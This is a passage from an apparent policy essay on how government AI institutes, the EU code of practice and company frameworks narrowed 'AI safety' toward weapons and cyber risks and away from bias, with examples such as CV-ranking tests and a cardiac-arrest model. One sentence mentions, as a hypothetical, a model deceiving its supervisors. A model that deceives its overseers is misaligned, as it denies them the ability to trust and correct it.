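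The division is also partly a matter of labels. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, reviews 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and finds much work on practical problems with existing systems, such as making models harder to fool and easier to understand. It warns that treating safety as a synonym for preventing extinction could drive away researchers who do not share that concern, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of extinction.

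However, even when a research field covers a wide range of problems, a government institute working in it may not. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help explain both why a model ranks women lower for an engineering job and why it deceives its supervisors. Researchers can develop interpretability methods without choosing between these two problems, but a government makes that choice when it decides which one to hire people to work on.

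Researchers may also see each other as competitors for the same money and attention. In their experiment with headlines, Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that ordinary readers trade concern about one AI risk for concern about another, but funders with limited budgets have to choose which research to support.

### The case for a narrow list

A small staff is one reason for an institute to do only a few things. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the British institute's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. The institute's criteria for choosing its work are sensible: the harm should be severe and widespread or threaten national security, the most advanced AI should make it worse, and a government body should be well placed to reduce it. Bias could reasonably fail the second and third criteria.

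Governments also have knowledge that nobody else can use. Testing whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon requires secret information, as DSIT noted in the 2023 mandate. By contrast, a small company, Coefficient Systems, tested for bias with a modest grant, in one of the four projects that DSIT funded. It asked nine language models to rank CVs that were identical except for the name, 200 times for each of four jobs. If one institute has to choose, it makes sense for it to do the work that nobody else can do.

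The results of that project support another argument for leaving bias to others. One of the models tended to favour women and black candidates for a job in human resources, and men and Asian candidates for a job in software engineering. An average over both jobs might have made the model look fair. Because bias depends so much on how people use a model, it may be best to look for it where employers use the model and equality law already applies. Britain's equality and data protection regulators, both of which supported DSIT's competition, could do this without an AI institute.

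A short list is also easier to enforce, because an auditor can check whether a company has tested for four named risks. A company required to consider "all social and ethical issues" could write a long report on only the easiest ones, just as a nanotechnology agency could have spent its whole ethics budget on training technicians.

Finally, an institute with a narrow remit may last longer. One that rules on what counts as bias will eventually anger a government, and companies that voluntarily give it access can also stop doing so. Both institutes survived 2025 with much of their work on weapons and cyberattacks intact, and they might not have if their remits had been broader.

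These arguments all assume that somebody else will deal with what the list leaves out. For this, Britain relied on a competition that was about to end, a unit that had just been broken up, and a department that no longer exists. Regulators remained, but they do not see models before release. Every employer who buys the product may then have to find a fault that the developer could have corrected once.

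A harm may also be both a fairness problem and a safety problem. Another of the four projects, at King's College London, studied a model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients. The team found that the model worked less well for people with short medical records, including emergency admissions, and that women were underrepresented in its training data. DSIT classed this as a fairness problem, but a patient whose cardiac arrest the model missed would probably call it a safety problem.

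The people affected by the two kinds of harm also differ in influence. Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and banks want protection from cyberattacks and can ask for it. A woman rejected for a job by a program may not know that a program was involved. If a list of harms reflects who can make a case, narrowing it will tend to remove harms to people like her first. This is Lewenstein's argument about power, and it seems stronger here than in most of his own examples.

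### Did the new wording change what people did?

In nanotechnology, spending on toxicity rose after White House officials told agencies to prioritize health and the environment, but laws and lobbying could explain much of the rise. The AI cases are better evidence because the dates are exact and some effects came quickly, though the fact that the wording came first doesn't prove it caused them.

| Change | What followed | Sign that the decision came before the wording |
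|---|---|---|
| Britain, February 2025 | No work on bias among the institute's six areas of risk | DSIT had broken up its ethics unit a month earlier |
| United States, June 2025 | Tests of Chinese models for propaganda | A new president, and new wording for outside researchers in March |
| EU code, July 2025 | Companies must assess four risks, and others only if their own process identifies them | Drafters had removed discrimination from the main list by March |
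| OpenAI, April 2025 | No persuasion rating in the next day's safety report | The same company chose both the categories and the tests |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Results on manipulation in the next major report | The EU code had required such an assessment since July |

Sometimes the people who write a definition of AI risk have already decided what to fund or test, and would have done the same under different wording. The definition then records their decision. But a definition can also cause neglect, when people who took no part in that decision stop working on an issue because the definition leaves it out.

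By this standard, the British change mostly reflected an earlier decision. The institute had done little visible work on bias, and ministers had already dispersed the ethics specialists. Even if Kyle had kept the old name and mandate, the institute would probably not have become a centre for research on discrimination. The American change also followed an election, and the new government's priorities would have affected the institute under any name.

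OpenAI's case is less clear. The company omitted the rating so soon after introducing the new framework that it must have planned both together. But employees who had no say in a framework later use it to decide which tests a release requires. A year later, an engineer who wanted to run a persuasion test would have to justify the time, whereas the old framework would have required a justification for skipping it. OpenAI's internal test plans would show how often this happens.

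The European code is the best evidence that definitions can direct work, because the companies that have to follow its list of risks did not write it. OpenAI had decided not to include manipulation among its tracked risks, but signing the code required the company to assess it. Companies would probably have tested for weapons and cyberattacks without the code, so manipulation provides the strongest evidence of its effect. If signatories publish assessments of manipulation but almost none of large-scale discrimination, and other companies publish neither, the difference would be hard to explain without the code's list.

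Leaving an issue out of an announcement also seems to have less effect than excluding it by name. Kyle's announcement never mentioned loss of control, and the institute's scientists continued to study it until a prime minister asked them for a letter about it. But Kyle did say that the institute would not focus on bias. A scientist there who noticed that a new model ranked job applicants by race would know that the problem was outside the institute's remit, and might not know who was responsible for it.
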